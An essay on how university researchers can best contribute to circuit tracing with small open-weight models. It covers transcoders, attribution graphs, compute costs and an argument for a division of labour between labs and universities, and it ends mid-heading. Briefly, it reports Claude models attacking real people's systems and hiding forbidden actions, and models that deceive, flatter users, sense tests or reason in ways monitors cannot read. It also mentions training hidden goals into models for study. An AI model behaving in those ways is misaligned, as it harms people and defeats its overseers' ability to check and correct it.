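# What academic researchers can best contribute to circuit tracing with small open models

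## How circuit tracing works and why outsiders cannot trace production models

Circuit tracing is a technique for working out how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. For a chosen prompt and output, the technique produces a diagram of the internal features that were active, with arrows showing how each feature affected the others and the output. Engineers design a language model's training procedure, but they do not write the computations that the model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

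Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the current form of circuit tracing in March 2025 and applied it to a model it was selling at the time. Researchers at universities and non-profits cannot do that. They work on open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, and mostly on small ones with up to about 15 billion parameters. Their best contributions depend on what the method requires of its users.

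### Layers, features and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, uses vectors of 2,304 numbers and passes them through 26 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token.

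Studying an MLP one neuron at a time works poorly because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

Transcoders are a way around this. A transcoder is a separately trained network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but through a much wider middle stage in which only a few units are active at a time. For an input vector h it computes:

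z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc turns h into a long list z of activations, and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec turns the rest into m̂, an estimate of the MLP's true output. The two b terms are learned constants. Training reduces both the difference between m̂ and the true output and the number of active units.

Those units are called features. Each has an encoder vector, the pattern that activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. One that responds to passages about Houston and the Alamo would be labeled "Texas".

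In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer, whereas in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. This makes explanations shorter. For a prompt about capital cities, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps with PLTs, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer.

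### From replacement model to attribution graph

Swapping every MLP for its transcoder gives the replacement model. On its own it is a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues built a CLT with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and the copy's top token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out the easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident.)

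So for each prompt they correct the copy. At every layer and position, they add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from each other position, and the scaling factors that keep the vectors at a steady size, using the original model's values on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way inside.

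The point of all this freezing is to make the remaining arithmetic simple. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t becomes one multiplication:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, meaning how strongly it responds on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of activity in the source. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write out the weight for PLTs as a product of three terms:

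w(s→t) = dec(s)ᵀ · J · enc(t)

The source adds its decoder vector, dec(s), to the residual stream, and the target responds to the pattern given by its encoder vector, enc(t). The Jacobian, J, is a matrix that maps a change at the source's layer and position to the resulting change at the target's. It sums every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention that does not pass through another MLP. With a CLT, the source has several decoder vectors, and the weight is the sum over all the layers between source and target.

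In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 6 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so the edge between them is 3. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5. The edges into a feature always sum to its total input, so the graph shows where all of that input came from, including any part from error nodes.

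All these edges form the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The software finds every edge into one target node with a single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, then repeats this for the next target.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly answered "B", and the graph traced that answer back to the token "B" in the list of options. The graph did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns. The researchers call their own graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this.

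Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. With A now standing for the table of rescaled edges, it adds up the strength of all paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The pruning algorithm uses B to calculate how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. By default, it keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. On one prompt about an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. The same calculation gives the replacement score, which is the share of influence that runs through features rather than error nodes. After pruning, a person still has to read the remaining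 features, label them and group those with similar roles.

The result describes the repaired copy, so for the original model it is only a hypothesis. Researchers test it by intervening on the original model, turning a group of features up or down and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention stays frozen, the method's definition of edges nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, so confirming that effect proves little. The informative effects are those further along, above all the effect on the output.

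### From Dallas to Austin

Gemma-2-2B predicts "Austin" as the most likely next token after the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model might get this answer in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it might link Dallas to Austin directly, if its training text mentioned them together often enough. Both routes give the same answer, so outputs on this prompt can't show which one the model used.

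In a joint review on the Neuronpedia website, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups found two kinds of path in the graph. In the two-step path, "Texas" features became active first and then drove "say Austin" features. There were also shortcut edges that ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested the Texas step in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open-source library for the method. Their "Texas" group has six features in layers 4 to 20, all at the position of the word "Dallas". They traced a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the matching "California" group. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original value, making these changes only in layers 16 to 21.

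Before the change, "Austin" had a probability of 0.441 and the runner-up, "not", had 0.077. Afterwards "Sacramento" led with 0.303 and "Austin" had fallen to 0.087.

If the model had relied only on the shortcut, Austin should have remained the top answer after the state was swapped. So the Texas step matters on this prompt, though it is harder to say how much. Factors of −4 and 10 are large interventions, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that they choose such factors by trial, probably because their features capture only part of the mechanism. The 0.087 that remains for Austin could come from the shortcut or from traces of "Texas" that the transcoder missed, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

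### The study outsiders could not repeat

The Dallas example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a CLT with 30 million features. Anthropic had released Haiku in October 2024 and was selling it as its lightweight model when the study appeared in March 2025. The study found a two-step path and a shortcut in Haiku too, and swapping Texas for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

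The study also traced behavior much more complex than recalling two-step facts. In one example, Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing those features changed the word that ended the second line. The researchers took this as evidence of planning. The published cases are ones where the method worked. The researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined, and they got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

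Outside groups have since repeated the method many times, but never on Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the software for open-weight models two months after the study. A university researcher who doubts the rabbit result can look through the graphs Anthropic published and check whether something similar happens in Gemma, but cannot train a second transcoder on Haiku to see whether the same features appear again.

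### What open weights fix and what they leave

One reason outsiders cannot trace production models is that the weights are secret, and every step of the method needs them. Training a transcoder requires recordings of each MLP's inputs and outputs, computing the Jacobian requires a backward pass through the model, and intervening requires overwriting activations mid-computation. A commercial interface that returns only text allows none of these.

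Open weights remove this obstacle completely. Anyone can do all three things to an open-weight model on their own machine, without asking permission. Yang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, did so with Gemma-3-4B and extended the method to prompts that contain images. But outsiders have four other disadvantages that open weights do much less to reduce.

**Computing power.** Tracing a prompt takes little compute once the transcoders exist. For Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU (the kind of chip AI models run on) with at least 15 GB of memory, which Google's free Colab service provides. For larger models, they recommend up to 40 GB. Training the transcoders takes much more compute, and for CLTs the amount rises steeply with the size of the model.

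Suppose a model has L layers of width d, and the CLT has F features per layer. A feature in the first layer has L decoder vectors, one in the second layer has L − 1, and one in the last layer has a single vector. Each vector holds d numbers, so the decoders have F·d·L(L+1)/2 parameters in total. PLTs have only one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature, for a total of 2·F·d·L parameters.

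An F of 16,384 is realistic, if modest. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used Google's ready-made transcoders with that many features per layer. The last column of the table gives the disk space needed to record the input and output of every MLP over a billion tokens of text, at two bytes per number.

| Model | L | d | PLT parameters | CLT decoder parameters | Recordings for a billion tokens |
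|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 1.1 billion | 4.6 billion | 131 TB |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2.0 billion | 13 billion | 240 TB |
| Llama 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 21 billion | 435 billion | 2,600 TB |

Moving from Gemma-2-2B to the 70-billion-parameter Llama makes the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) 11 times bigger and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) 33 times bigger. The CLT then has about six times as many parameters as Llama itself.

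In the Neuronpedia review, Lindsey and colleagues advise storing each of the CLT's parameters in two bytes, but they found that the two further numbers the training algorithm keeps for each parameter had to stay at four bytes each. At ten bytes per parameter in total, training the Gemma CLT takes about 130 GB of memory, or two of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips, and training the Llama one takes more than fifty chips, not counting memory for the data.

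The figures in the storage column match what groups have found in practice. The same review reports that recording activations for a billion tokens from a 1B Llama model takes more than 130 TB. Most groups avoid storing this much by keeping a buffer of about a million tokens and refilling it during training. Compression also helps. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reduced the recordings for a 300-million-token run on Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB.

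That run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, for a CLT with 65,536 features per layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,844 for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On one machine with eight H100s, the first would take a little over a day and the second about twenty days.

PLTs take less compute to train, though the final training run is often less than half of the total. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 140 hours on H200s, a successor to the H100, to train five transcoders covering all the layers of Gemma 3 4B. Trial runs to find good settings took about 300 hours on just one layer of the same model. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports roughly 800 hours on the newer B200s for its transcoders, including debugging. Once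 the transcoders are trained, a single workstation GPU is enough to reproduce the paper's other main experiments.

All of these budgets are within reach of a university group. A large model with a dictionary of features as big as Anthropic's would need much more compute. The two estimates for Gemma fit a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of training text. By that rule, the 435-billion-parameter CLT in the table would take around 1,500 H100-hours per billion tokens, which some groups could still afford, but it would have only 1.3 million features. For Haiku, Anthropic used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens. A CLT on that scale for the 70B Llama would have some 10 trillion decoder parameters and need more than half a million H100-hours. Code that skips inactive features could in principle cut this by a factor of up to 40, to about 14,000 H100-hours,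 so the true figure is very uncertain. Even 14,000 is more than three times the estimate for the 9B Gemma.

Although open weights do not lower these costs, sharing does, because one group can pay for the training and everyone else can download the result. The software's PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists ready-made PLTs for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

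**Engineering staff.** PLTs can be trained a few layers at a time. A CLT has to train all its layers together, which usually means splitting it over several GPUs that exchange partial results at every step. If it needs more than the eight GPUs in a typical machine, the links between machines can slow training. Getting this right takes specialist skill. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, who thank Anthropic's systems, security and model-training teams for making it possible. A doctoral student with a cluster account has the same equations but very little of that help. Draye and colleagues, who work mainly at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen and the University of Toronto, wrote their library partly because companies such as Anthropic do not release their training code. Open weights don't directly solve this problem either, but shared code does.

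**Unavailable training data.** A transcoder works best on text that resembles its training data. Anthropic trained the Haiku CLT on a mixture of pretraining data (the large body of general text a model first learns from) and finetuning data (the material that later shapes it into an assistant). Outsiders seldom have either, because companies that publish a model's weights usually keep its training data private. Outsiders use substitutes instead, such as OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages used by Draye and colleagues, or the mixture of text and captioned images that Yang and colleagues assembled themselves.

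It is not clear how much this reduces accuracy, but it may matter most for unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could not trace the refusal back to its source, even with a CLT trained on the company's own data. They suggest that the prompt was too unlike ordinary text. A group that has to guess at a model's finetuning data should expect this problem more often. Groups can avoid guessing only with the few models whose makers publish the data along with the weights.

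**Behaviours that small models lack.** In the Neuronpedia review, Lindsey and colleagues remark that the behaviours people have traced in small models, and the mechanisms behind them, are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Part of the reason is ability, since a model that cannot keep to a rhyme scheme will show no planning for rhymes. Finetuning is another likely reason. Anthropic found a circuit in Haiku in which features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, and used it to study why the model sometimes makes things up about people it does not know. A model that has learned only to continue text, not to decline questions, may have no such circuit.

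Open weights help with this only as far as the open model shows the behaviour being studied. Larger open-weight models share more behaviours with production models, and the bottom row of the table lists the costs of tracing them with a CLT.

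## What comparative advantage means for research, and the case for dividing the work

A university group that cannot trace Claude can still develop tracing methods, test them, build tools for others, or press companies for access. It can't do all of these well, and the right choice depends partly on what the companies already do. Economists analyze such choices with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade.

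A team has an absolute advantage in a task if it can do more of it in a year than another team can. The opportunity cost of a task is what else the team could have done with the same time. A team has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost is lower than the other team's. With two teams and two tasks, one team may be better at both tasks, but it can't have a comparative advantage in both. If it gives up less of task B than the other team does for each unit of task A, it must give up more of A for each unit of B.

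### An invented example

A validation tests a tracing method on cases where researchers already know the right answer. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in a year a lab team can make 10 traces of a large model or run 5 validations, while a university team can make 1 trace or run 3 validations.

The lab is better at both tasks, but it gives up only half a validation (5 ÷ 10) for each trace, while the university gives up three (3 ÷ 1). For each validation, the lab gives up two traces and the university gives up a third of a trace. So the lab has the comparative advantage in tracing and the university has it in validation.

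| Arrangement | Traces | Validations |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams split their time equally | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 |
| The university only validates; the lab spends 80% of its time tracing | 8 + 0 = 8 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The second arrangement yields two and a half more traces and no fewer validations, although neither team works harder or gets better at anything.

How far the teams should divide the work depends on how much a trace is worth relative to a validation. If one trace is worth w validations, a year of the university's time is worth w validations if it traces and 3 if it validates, so it should validate as long as w is below 3. A year of the lab's time is worth 10w or 5, so it should trace as long as w is above 0.5. Between those values, each team should do only the task in which it has the comparative advantage. If w is above 3, even the university should trace, although it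 is slower at it than the lab. The teams can use the theory to decide who should do which task first, but somebody still has to judge how much of each the world needs.

### The argument and its premises

Applied to circuit tracing, the argument for dividing the work runs like this:

1. Labs trace production models at a lower opportunity cost than outside researchers do.
2. The labs' interpretability staff have little time to spare.
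3. Outside researchers publish their results, and labs can use them.
4. So outside researchers should leave production models to the labs and specialize in something else.

Premise 1 looks safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 strategy statement by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists access to frontier models, their training data and a lot of compute among the advantages of working inside the company. The university's figure for production models is really 0, because it doesn't have their weights. If it spent half its year trying to trace them anyway, the equal split would yield 5 traces and 4 validations, compared with 8 and 4 under specialization, as before. That makes the case for specializing stronger but also rather trivial, since it's obvious without a theory of trade that a team shouldn't spend half its year on something it can't do.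 The figure of 1 better fits very large open-weight models, which a university can trace at great expense, so it has a real choice about whether to do so.

The case for dividing the work is weaker where it assumes that labs will trace models and universities will supply the methods, because so far the two kinds of work have not been separate. Anthropic's researchers developed circuit tracing and applied it to Haiku in the same period. They have since done much the same with another method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a vector of internal activity in plain English and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, then published the code and trained versions for open models. People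 who work on a production model every day probably find out quickly where their methods break, which should help them design better ones. Validation is easier to separate from tracing production models, because nobody knows the true mechanisms of those models well enough to check a method against them.

Premise 2 has some support. Google DeepMind says that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which worked on the audits of two Claude models, has five people. But it also says that AI agents now carry out some interpretability investigations themselves, which could make staff time less scarce. Busy people also have little time to make use of outside help. In the example, a validation takes the lab a fifth of a year, or a little over ten weeks. If finding an outside validation, checking it and adapting it to the lab's own model took longer, the lab would do better to run its own.

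Premise 3 is the most open to doubt. Suppose labs use only a share u of the university's validations. A year of university validation then spares the lab 3u validations, which frees enough time for 6u traces. If the university had spent the year tracing instead, it would have made one trace. With these numbers, specializing produces more traces if labs use more than one in six of the university's validations. If the university can't trace at, all, specializing helps as long as labs use any of them. If labs ignore outside work, the gain disappears. A lab that wants four validations then has to do them all itself, which takes 80% of its year and leaves time for two traces instead of eight.

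Labs do use some outside work. The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method from 2026, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A post on the forum LessWrong then proposed the R-lens, which changes the method's backward pass. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had used that change in a new version that reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. This case shows that a lab can adopt ideas from a public forum. It doesn't show how often those ideas come from universities, because lab employees post on LessWrong too.

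A lab can also use outside work by acquiring the company that does it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, over an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. An acquisition would let one lab use the results, but it might also stop their publication, and then the "public" half of the premise would no longer hold.

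Even a lab that wants to use a result can't count on it working. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that single MLP neurons are much easier to describe than most researchers have assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but regretted that outsiders have no idea whether it applies to lab models with secret architectures, though the post calls it fairly reasonable to expect that at least some of it does. Machine learning has a discouraging record of results carrying over to new settings. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) recalls that five years earlier his group tried published improvements to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in a new implementation, and most gave no benefit. He names two exceptions that have held up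 since, mixture-of-experts layers and an MLP variant called SwiGLU.

That study covered methods for improving models, and interpretability methods may transfer better or worse. But it gives outsiders a reason to test a method on many models and in several codebases before they offer it to anyone, as Raffel recommends. A division of labor also gives researchers a respectable excuse for choosing only toy problems that show off a method, in the hope that somebody else will use it for something more important. Potts (2025) warns against this practice in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting of academic and industry researchers.

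The argument also depends on the assumption that labs will put the time they save into tracing. Two of the leading teams have since announced other plans.

### Two labs change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it said it had given up that goal in favor of "pragmatic interpretability". The team now recommends that a project start from a "North Star", a stepping-stone toward the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and measure progress on a "proxy task" that can be done with today's models. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if those fail.

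One reason was that models had become more interesting, since they now showed behavior, such as deception and awareness of being tested, that earlier researchers could only speculate about. The other was that the team was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders that break a layer's activity into features. It had spent much of 2024 on them, grading them by how accurately they reconstructed that activity with few active features, and later concluded that it had learned little from this score. It learned more from practical tests, several of which went badly. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

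The team expects the same lessons to apply to transcoders, which is bad news for circuit tracing. It still credits cross-layer transcoders with the discovery of planning in Claude, and says that anyone who already has a trained one should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

Google DeepMind addressed its appeal to academia as well as industry, and suggested that simple methods might suit outsiders especially well because these methods need less compute. It also urged readers to choose problems according to their comparative advantage, meaning the skills that set interpretability researchers apart from other safety researchers, such as working with a model's internals or investigating one odd behavior until they can explain it. This is a looser idea than Ricardo's because it leaves out opportunity costs, and it compares types of researcher rather than labs with universities. The team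 says it largely left the lab's own privileges out of the advice, so a doctoral student who follows it may end up working on the same problems as the company's staff, with worse access.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later, on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalize.

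The reasons were mostly increased demand for other investigations. Claude models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents needed explaining. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the terms of the example, the lab's opportunity cost of a trace has gone up, because time spent on an attribution graph now takes time away from these investigations.

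### Neglected or unrewarding?

If labs spend less time decomposing models into features and circuits, outside researchers might see an opportunity to contribute, or they might conclude that the work isn't worth pursuing and stop doing it too.

The two readings have opposite effects on a project's value, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an outside group gives a decomposition project a 20% chance of producing something useful, and there is a 50% chance that a lab would have produced the same result anyway. The group's own contribution is then worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 10% of a success. Suppose the labs then leave the area, and the chance of duplication falls to 10%. If the group keeps its 20% estimate, the project's value rises to 18%. If it takes the departure as a sign that the true chance was only 10%, the value falls to 9%. The departure makes the project more valuable only if the group's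 estimate should stay above about 11%.

Anthropic's announced reason for leaving doesn't apply outside the company, because outsiders can't investigate the incidents that drew its team away. That reason also provides little evidence about whether decomposition works. Google DeepMind's reasons apply much more fully to academics. It found that the features miss part of what a model does and that this error shows no sign of going away, and a university's transcoders will have the same problem.

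The area is probably not empty, either. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Google DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He defended the goal of full understanding and pointed to steady progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. Goodfire works on circuits of neurons. Anthropic kept publishing such work even as its priorities shifted. For example, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) took apart a one-layer model to study connections that exist only because features share space and that are useless or harmful. Google DeepMind says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, but its impression in 2025 was that most people in the field still preferred curiosity-driven basic science.

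Potts, who calls interpretability one of his favorite research areas, wrote in August 2025 that he could not point to a safety success from it. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely flattering toward its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the outputs and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without using circuits. Labs have since used interpretability to audit models before release, so his statement is out of date for the field as a whole. It is less out of date for circuits, because the audits that Google DeepMind and Fraser-Taliente et al. describe relied on other tools.

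Training another transcoder with slightly lower reconstruction error looks like a bad use of an academic researcher's time, since the team with the most experience using that metric no longer trusts it. Studying why the error persists, or whether a graph is right despite it, is a better use of that time because it addresses a problem the labs themselves have complained about and doesn't require a production model.

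Google DeepMind offers some unintended support for this. It says that when a model is far from future systems, most insights about the model itself are not directly useful, and researchers mainly learn which methods work. It is skeptical of research on very small models such as GPT-2 Small, whose quirks may not generalize, and wants such projects to meet a higher standard. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to the models that outsiders now trace, which are mostly much bigger. Gemma-2-2B, for example, is roughly twenty times the size of GPT-2 Small. A finding about how Gemma recalls state capitals matters less than evidence on whether the method that produced it can be trusted.

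### Can anyone plan research this way?

In the leading comment on Google DeepMind's statement, a user whom others in the thread call Richard attacks this whole style of reasoning, including the appeal to comparative advantage. Richard argues that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the biggest breakthroughs will matter. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

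David Bau, an academic interpretability researcher, made a similar case in a workshop talk. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses Galileo as its example. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, a very useful product. Dutch spectacle-makers then combined lenses into spyglasses, and Galileo improved the magnification from about three times to twenty. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because the instrument could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

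Google DeepMind anticipated this objection and conceded much of it, agreeing that undirected work may well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it. But the team thinks curiosity already attracts more researchers than its results justify, so the next researcher to choose should lean toward directed work. It suggests following a hunch freely for a fixed period, which for the team is two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. A user named Rohin added in the comment thread that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

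The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they were drawn from a list of successes, and nobody has counted the curious astronomers who found nothing. One of Bau's readers also objected that Galileo had a reason to look up, since he was already deep in the dispute over whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and edited the text. His argument still supports choosing deep questions without asking who will use the answers, which is compatible with a division of labor. Galileo's choice was largely consistent with comparative advantage, since he took a tool that craftsmen had developed for customers and used it on a question that no customer was paying for.

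The objection does point to a real limit. The example works because both teams know how many traces and validations they can produce. Nobody knows how much a search for a new theory will produce in a year, so the same calculation can't be done for that kind of work. Comparative advantage is still a reason for a curious outsider not to count on having access to Claude's weights.

### Whose purposes does the work serve?

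Under Premise 3, outside results are valuable when labs use them. Raffel objects to this standard. He argues that calling academic research useless because companies can't use it assumes that research exists to improve products or make money. His lab has often taken the opposite view as a guiding principle, and it started a program to help decentralized communities build powerful models together without a large company. Raffel was writing about machine learning in general, but his point applies equally to interpretability.

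The analogy with trade is imperfect because countries that specialize get paid for their exports, while a university that validates methods for Anthropic gets in return only what Anthropic chooses to publish. Dividing the work therefore benefits both sides only if they want the same thing. An outsider who mainly wants companies to be safer can accept the premise, but one who wants to understand minds, or to help people run their own models, needs a different list of users. Raffel notes that most researchers and practitioners work at fairly small scales, and a method that helps them is useful whatever happens at the frontier.

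If anything, the wider list strengthens the case for specializing, because companies have little reason to serve some of these users. Raffel reports that a former Google colleague thought his decentralized program was remarkably well suited to academia because it lay outside the business of large companies. Bau's candidate is interpretability that uses models to expand what people understand, for example by teaching them things that an AI has learned and no human knew. He thinks this is the most important kind of interpretability and that the field does too little of it.

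Still, anyone concerned about the danger from production models needs the labs, because only they can apply a method to those models unless outsiders get access.

### When the metric takes over

Other critics of Google DeepMind's advice fear that proxy tasks will crowd out understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh distinguishes two scoreboards. One records whether researchers have learned something true about how a model works, and the other records whether a number, such as the rate of deception, has changed. On the second scoreboard, work on a model's internals competes with methods that take less effort. If funding and attention follow that scoreboard, only research that beats those methods will survive, whether or not it teaches anyone anything.

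The blog's main example is the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who warn that the model writing the descriptions could describe structure that isn't there, and that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given description. So a description of Claude thinking about being in a test might be made up. yogesh concludes that such methods may fail on both scoreboards in the long run.

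So far they have not failed on the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents equipped with the method beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they confirmed their findings about Claude by independent means. Google DeepMind's answer to the general worry is that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. For example, someone who claims to know why a model misbehaves can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, then test the prediction. The team accepts that people who optimize a proxy too hard will end up optimizing for its quirks, and tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own tests. Its experience with sparse autoencoders also shows that research aimed at understanding can end up optimizing for metrics, such as reconstruction error.

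I doubt that every researcher should commit to one scoreboard, as yogesh demands, but the demand fits a division of labor.

A company with a model to release next month has to care about the score, but a university group has no release date and can spend a year testing whether circuit tracing describes a model correctly. It can use the circuit-tracing tools that Anthropic has published for open models.

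### What productivity figures miss

The invented example gives every trace the same value, whoever makes it. But a company that traces its own product has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the work, so an independent trace is worth more. The example can show how much more it would have to be worth to change the conclusion.

Suppose a company gave the university enough access to make its one trace a year. To make it, the university would have to give up three validations, which would have freed the lab to make six more traces. So the university should accept only if one independent trace is worth more than six of the lab's own. It probably isn't for routine questions, but it could be for a disputed result, because six more traces by the same team with the same transcoder may repeat whatever error was in the first.

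Google DeepMind's statement gives a small example of why independence is valuable. The team considers whether it favors practical work because it has to prove its usefulness to Google. It replies that it has a lot of autonomy, and that people outside the AGI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, have argued for broadly the same approach. The second reply is more persuasive, and the team could give it only because outsiders had made that argument.

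Defenders of the division can reply that validation is also an independent check. University researchers can test a tracing method on a small model where the right answer is known, without anyone's permission. If the method fails, that casts doubt on every trace a company has made with it. But a company using a sound method can still select its results unfairly, because it decides which prompts to trace and which graphs to publish. Work on Gemma can't reveal what the company left out.

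## Developing tracing methods on small models

Some papers on circuit tracing report a finding about a model, while others contribute a method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used ready-made transcoders to reach a finding about how the Qwen-3 models plan. A method, such as a new kind of transcoder or a quicker way to label a graph, can be used on models its inventors never studied. A method paper claims that its procedure gives better graphs than the old one for the same effort.

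Outside researchers can't study Claude's internals, but Anthropic can apply their methods to Claude. Small models are useful for developing these methods because comparing candidates takes many training runs. Researchers have to tune each candidate, train it at several levels of sparsity (how few features are active at once) and ideally repeat everything from different random starting weights. A university can afford dozens of such runs on a model with 100 million parameters, and perhaps one on a very large model. A company can then train only the best design at full size, assuming that the design that works best on the small model also works best on the large one.

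### From Pythia and GPT-2 to Haiku

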